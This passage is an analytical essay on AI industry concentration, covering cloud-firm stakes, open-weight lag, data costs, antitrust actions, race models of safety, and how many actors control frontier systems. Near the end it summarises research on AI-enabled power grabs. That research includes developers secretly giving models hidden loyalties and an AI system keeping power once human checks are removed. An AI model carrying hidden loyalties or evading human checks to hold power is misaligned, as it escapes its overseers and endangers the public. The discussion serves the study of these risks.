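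The cloud firms also own large stakes in the developers. Anthropic's prospectus projected stakes of 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The two stakes were worth over $300 billion when Anthropic listed its shares in November, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Both companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with them. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. It received nearly half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and it owned about 27 percent of the company after a restructuring that October.

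A stake like this weakens the owner's reason to compete. Suppose Google and Anthropic both want a contract that would earn either of them $10 million in profit. If Google wins it, Google gives up the $1.4 million share of the profit it would have had through its stake if Anthropic had won. If Anthropic would also have rented Google's chips for the work, Google gives up another $3 million in profit. Winning the contract is then worth only $5.6 million to Google, so it has less reason to cut its price.

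According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Amazon's and Google's shares in the company generally carry no votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most questions. Anthropic also spreads its dependence by renting computing capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Without the cloud firms' money, there might be no independent developer for them to compete with. Their stakes have probably increased the number of developers but made competition less intense.

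### Private models and AI that speeds up research

Every estimate of the open-weight lag compares models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses each new model internally for three months before selling it, an open-weight model that seems three months behind is six months behind.

The private model matters most if it helps build the next one. More than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products goes through Claude, and its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, according to PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

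Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and its AI lets it do two months' worth of research every month, while the follower's weaker AI lets it do one and a half. The leader would be nine months' worth of research ahead after one year and fifteen after two.

The example assumes that followers have only their own weaker AI. In practice they can rent the leader's released model or download an open one, which narrows the difference in speed. The leader and its followers also need chips to test ideas, and faster programming doesn't supply those. The measured lags don't show a widening gap so far. AISI's figure for the lag in cybersecurity fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and major open-weight releases have mostly trailed by two to six months since 2024. However, a developer that pulled ahead in private would not show up in these figures until it released something.

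### The dispute over training data

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission warned that companies with huge stores of data could gain an advantage in generative AI that nobody could overcome. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, Abbott and Marar argue that this has not happened. Developers can collect public web pages, buy data from brokers, license books and newspapers, or use one model to write training examples for another. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI, but OpenAI still led them. By November 2024, 17 developers had models that beat GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of the previous year. Abbott and Marar also say that data are a cost like any other, which is close to Stigler's view that an expense everyone pays is not a barrier.

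But newcomers may have to pay more for training data than the early developers, who took material from the web without paying for it. The price has risen since. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth over $250 million across five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. Küsters and Kullas think such costs could shut out small developers, although they rate data as a smaller problem than computing and note that collective licensing could make it cheaper. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that a model that had memorised song lyrics infringed copyright, so a European newcomer may face stricter rules than an American one.

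The News Corp agreement costs $50 million a year, less than a tenth of a percent of what Anthropic spends. A company that can afford the computing for a frontier model can also afford to license news articles, so the obstacle for large developers is computing. The same bill could bankrupt a ten-person company that wants to train a specialised model, so licensed data are an obstacle for small developers.

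Records of how people use a model are harder to buy. Each time a programmer accepts or rejects Claude's suggestion, Anthropic receives feedback that a new developer can't get from a broker. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), thinks training directly on such feedback could let closed developers pull clearly ahead of open-weight ones. Abbott and Marar's best evidence against this is OpenAI's early lead over companies with more users, but those users were searching and posting photos, which taught the companies little about answering questions. The chatbot shares they report also fit their argument poorly, since ChatGPT still had 61 percent of use a year after 17 rivals had beaten GPT-4.

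### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have studied the cloud firms' partnerships with AI developers, including their stakes in them, more than they have restricted them. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission's staff reported that these partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud firms confidential information about the developers. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. Non-voting shares are even less likely to count as control.

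Competition authorities have done more about cloud computing and distribution. An inquiry by Britain's competition authority recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud. That September an American court barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. In November the European Commission began examining Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under its law on dominant digital platforms, and in December it opened a case on whether Meta was shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. In 2026 the US Justice Department turned to chips, with inquiries into Nvidia's deals with Groq and Hugging Face.

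Küsters and Kullas object that European investigations take three to five years, during which the leading developer may change several times. They want monthly monitoring of the market and faster reviews of large partnerships. Abbott and Marar would leave AI to existing antitrust law, applied after harm occurs, because forcing companies to share data would discourage them from collecting it. The OECD takes a position between the two, warning that acting early may slow innovation and acting late may leave concentration too entrenched to undo.

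The best timing for regulation probably differs by stage of the supply chain. A rule written for the leading model developer of 2024 would have targeted the wrong company by 2026. Nvidia's share of AI chips has stayed high for years, and the same firms would still be in place after a slow investigation of chips or cloud contracts.

### How supplier power reaches firms that rent models

If AI makes up 10 percent of an accountancy firm's costs and the AI supplier raises its price by half, the firm's costs rise by 5 percent. If every accountancy firm uses the same supplier, they can all raise their fees without any gaining an advantage over the others. Clients then pay more, and the supplier takes part of the savings from AI.

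Unequal terms do more to help incumbents. If the largest accountancy firm negotiates a 30 percent discount, its costs are 3 percent lower than everyone else's. If customers are as sensitive to price as those in Firooz and colleagues' model, that advantage would raise its sales by roughly 17 percent. Anthropic's prospectus mentions contractual discounts but not who receives them, though buyers who spend millions usually get better terms than those who spend hundreds.

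A supplier can also restrict access to its best model. The OECD warns that developers may give early or exclusive access to large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. There can be good reasons for this, since a model that finds software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands and a bank is easier to vet than an unknown customer. Even so, a small security company would be at a disadvantage if it had to look for flaws with an older model while its largest rival used the new one.

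Open-weight models limit the power that leading AI suppliers have over their customers. An accountant whose supplier doubles its prices can switch to an open model a few months older, and for drafting letters the difference hardly matters. This limit is weaker where the newest model is worth a great deal, as in cybersecurity, and where a customer refuses to use Chinese models and must accept an American one six months behind. It is also weaker for firms that have built their work around one supplier's agents. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs do not fade in the same way.

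## What each outcome means for the number of actors who control frontier systems

An accountant who switches to an open-weight model no longer depends on one supplier's prices, but still has no say in what the next frontier model will be able to do. The people who do have a say control frontier systems in at least one of four ways:

- They decide what to train and how quickly.
- They hold the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it.
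- They own the computers that train and run the model.
- They have the legal power to stop it.

Different organisations can hold different powers over the same model. Anthropic decides how to train Claude and holds its weights, but Amazon, Google and SpaceX own many of the computers Anthropic uses. Congress could pass a law that binds all four companies.

### Today's controllers

| Meaning of control | Who has it | Rough number |
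|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to train | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX | 5 |
| Holding frontier weights | The same five, and probably some cloud companies that resell their models | 5 to 8 |
| Owning computing capacity | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of it | 5 |
| Legal power to stop a system | The United States and China, each over its own companies | 2 |

The list of five developers comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing capacity each one used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI lab 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be as low as 1 million or as high as 2.5 million. If each developer's share of the total were its market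 share, the HHI would be 0.22, close to the 0.20 of five equal firms, so no developer was far ahead in computing capacity.

A looser definition would lengthen the list, starting with Moonshot, whose best open-weight model trails by about three months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Few of them could pay for a frontier model today. The number of people who decide may also be smaller than the number of companies, since Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes at their company and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta.

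The five largest owners of AI computing capacity had 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Only Google and Meta are also on the list of developers, so the two lists include eight companies in total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computers they use, but that may change. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that both want their own computers, and Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026) reports that the developers are becoming large data centre companies. If they owned their computers, the cloud companies would have less power over them.

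Most of this activity falls under American law. All five developers are American, and China has only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. The US government could pass a law to stop a system, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the five developers and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, gives nobody that power. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. President Trump called it "morally binding", and its text refers only vaguely to later laws, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

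### How ordinary industries could change the count

Suppose AI helps newcomers, and 100,000 small firms each pay a developer $20,000 a year. The developer earns $2 billion and loses only 0.001% of that if one customer leaves. If ten large firms each pay $200 million instead, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a tenth of the revenue to get a discount, early access, or a commitment to keep an old model running. Small firms can still hurt a developer by leaving in large numbers, as programmers did when better coding tools appeared. But they can't negotiate over what it trains next, so they fund the developer without having a say in those decisions.

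Dominant companies could also build their own models, which would add to the number of developers, but very few can afford a frontier one. Anthropic spends an estimated $30 billion to $56 billion a year on everything except serving customers, while Walmart, one of the world's two largest companies by sales, makes a profit of around $20 billion. A dominant bank or retailer is therefore more likely to adapt somebody else's model, so it would hold weights without being a frontier developer. Technology companies are the exception. The largest have committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory, including $811 billion from Google but only $57 billion from Apple (Shilov 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*).

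Large companies also reduce the number of model developers by hiring away their staff. Inflection trained its own models until Microsoft hired most of its employees, and Nvidia has done much the same with Poolside.

If open-weight models force prices down towards the cost of running a model, a developer with no other business can't pay to train its next model and drops out. It could avoid this by selling finished products, where margins are better, as Anthropic did with its legal plug-in. Developers that succeed at this become dominant companies in other industries, so the number of frontier developers may hold steady while each controls more.

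Each open-weight release gives thousands of people a capable system without increasing the number of actors who control frontier systems. In cybersecurity, open models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, so a criminal group with rented chips gets the abilities that leading developers had about half a year earlier. Thin margins threaten these releases, since a company that gives its weights away still has to pay for training them.

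### Four combinations

The table combines how sales divide in ordinary markets with how many companies supply frontier AI. The numbers are rough guesses based on what it costs to stay at the frontier.

| | Few frontier developers | Many frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms share ordinary markets | 2 to 4 independent developers or technology giants | About 10, some of them living on sales of AI alone |
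| A few giants lead ordinary markets | 2 to 4, with large customers as junior partners | 8 to 10, most of them owned by giants |

If small firms thrive but only a few AI developers survive, the economy will look like the one electricity created, in which thousands of workshops bought power from the same station. Governments eventually regulated electricity companies because their customers were too small to bargain, and governments would be the main check on AI developers too.

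If large incumbents lead ordinary markets and few AI developers survive, the developers' large customers have some influence over frontier systems. A bank with a billion-dollar contract, for example, might demand that a model refuse certain requests. More companies than just the developers would then have a say, but they would all be large and have similar interests.

A market with many developers and many small firms is possible only if spending on AI rises far higher or frontier systems stop getting more expensive to build. Of the possible outcomes, this one is the hardest for a single group to dominate, but it also makes a common safety rule the hardest to agree on.

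If giant companies are present throughout the industry and there are many developers, most of those developers would fund their models with profits from other businesses, as Google does. The number of developers could overstate how many are independent. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, so the three companies may behave like fewer than three separate developers.

### Whether ordinary markets matter much

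By the earlier bound, at most G/F developers can survive on sales, where G is their combined gross profit and F is what each must spend to keep up. If they sell $100 billion of AI a year, serving customers costs $40 billion, and F is $20 billion, then G is $60 billion and the market supports at most three developers.

| Change | Calculation | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60/20 | 3 |
| Giants buy half the AI and get 30 percent off | 45/20 | 2 |
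| Customers buy twice as much AI | 120/20 | 6 |
| The cost of keeping up triples | 60/60 | 1 |

In this example, concentration among the customers removes one developer. The other changes are larger and realistic. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. So the amount of AI that businesses buy probably matters more to the number of developers than how evenly sales are divided among those businesses.

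Computing capacity could become an even tighter limit. A newcomer can still rent chips because the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch AI expects that those developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

Governments can change the number of actors who control frontier systems faster than any market can. They can reduce it by allowing developers to merge, or increase it by starting a public project. The United States could in principle put several developers into a single national programme. Combining five developers this way would leave one actor, however widely other businesses had adopted AI.

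A few ordinary markets matter a great deal to the number of frontier developers, because their profits pay for frontier models. Google funds its models from search advertising, Meta from social media, and Amazon and Microsoft from the cloud. If chatbots took most of Google's search business, Google would lose its dominance in search and the number of frontier developers might fall from five to four.

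### Why fewer developers might be safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the best-known argument for having few actors. They model teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, because safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

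A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win as to win itself. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams know nobody's ability, including their own, so each expects to win with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. It loses ε/n, because its AI is now more likely to fail if it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

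s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two competing teams both choose complete safety. Five competing teams each choose s = 0.4, a 60 percent chance of disaster, because each is unlikely to win and so has less to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues also model cases where teams know only their own ability or every team's ability. The table applies their formulas with e = 0.5. When µ is 1, dropping all safety helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest. When µ is 6, ability counts for much more.

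| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about ability | 0 percent | 60 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Its own ability | 56 percent | 72 percent | 2.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Every team's ability | 42 percent | 67 percent | 8 percent | 19 percent |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but the middle row has an exception. When teams know only their own ability, only the weaker ones take risks. With µ = 6, each team cuts safety if its ability is below 1.5 when there are two teams, or below 3 when there are five. The most able team wins, so the winner takes a risk only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is 6 percent with two teams and 3 percent with five.

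AI developers publish test scores for their models, so their situation seems closest to the bottom row, where extra teams always make the outcome worse. Unreleased models shift their situation somewhat towards the middle row. The race model also assumes the race ends once one team finishes, which fits a sudden breakthrough better than a market where the leader changes every few months.

Gan (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Developers that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three racing developers, a figure taken from a published scenario. On that assumption, the model's estimate is 53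 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four or five.

An agreement among developers affects the risk of catastrophe far more than the number of developers does. If one binding rule sets the pace for all three developers, Gan's estimate of that risk falls from 75 to 6 percent. If only one developer slows to that pace, the other two continue almost as fast as before, and the risk is still 57 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

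The case for fewer developers therefore depends largely on whether fewer can agree more easily. There is good reason to think they can, because fewer pairs of developers would have to check on each other. Three companies form three pairs, five form ten, and ten form forty-five. Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race adds that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten.

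But even two firms may fail to agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could slow down together while safety research catches up, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September. When the danger is low, the model has no equilibrium in which two evenly matched firms permanently keep to a slower pace. Presumably neither stands to lose enough from the danger to give up the profit of leading. Agreements between a few large companies also look like cartels. Gan suggests separating rules on the pace of research, which could be lawful, from agreements on prices.

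Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms put a larger share of their resources into speed when they have more competitors. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even when they expect to lose from the race, since a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether they raced or not. Extra resources increase the risk in a crowded race but reduce it in a small one, where firms spend more of them on safety. Their suggestions include having fewer competitors with more money each, and a cautious public project. Switzerland is pursuing a project similar to this, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

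Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms rush when being first is an advantage, but may hold back to let a rival discover the dangers at its own expense. Openness could also end a race without reducing the number of developers. In Gan's model, developers that publish every discovery immediately slow to the agreed pace because nobody can get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

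### Why more developers might be safer

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a danger of having few actors control frontier systems, which is that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work could remove that obstacle. They describe three ways it might happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. A developer could secretly make a model loyal to the developer, and the army could later adopt it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

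Several developers of similar strength are a good defence against any one of them having sole access to frontier systems, because the others would have AI that could detect an attack by one of them and help resist it. Even five developers offer little protection if one is privately a year ahead of the others.

Having five developers is a weaker defence against the other dangers. All five are under one government's jurisdiction, and a president who wanted loyal AI could put pressure on each of them. More developers also mean more companies in which somebody might give an AI a hidden loyalty. Open-weight models give some power to everyone, including people who would misuse it.

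The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because many people can hold a veto even when there are few developers. Courts, outside auditors and a company's own staff can all block misuse if they can see it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties and auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, both of which are possible with three developers. By their reasoning, a national AI project with one director and no outside access would be the worst arrangement, although it would end the race between domestic developers.

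The dangers also overlap, because someone who relies on AI to seize power has to remove the human checks on that AI, which would make it easier for a badly designed system to keep the power for itself.

### Protection that depends less on the number

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on who controls frontier systems. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that work regardless of who has one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. For example, keeping offline backups and fixing software flaws quickly would help protect a hospital from both a criminal with an open model and a rogue employee at a large developer.

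Kapoor and colleagues are confident partly because organisations change slowly. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and if AI's effects arrive at that speed, institutions will have time to adapt. The group also takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. In its first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

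People who worry about races and coups can reply that slow adoption by ordinary businesses is weak evidence of how fast a developer can use its own AI, since a company can automate its research without waiting for hospitals to reorganise. Resilience also works better against many moderately capable attackers than against one with a large lead, because defenders can prepare only for abilities they know about.

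Open models lag behind frontier models, which gives defenders some time. If a hospital's security supplier can use a frontier model from the day it is released, the supplier has several months to find and fix flaws before criminals can download something as good. The hospital loses that head start if the developer offers its best model only to large banks, or if the hospital takes a year to install an update.
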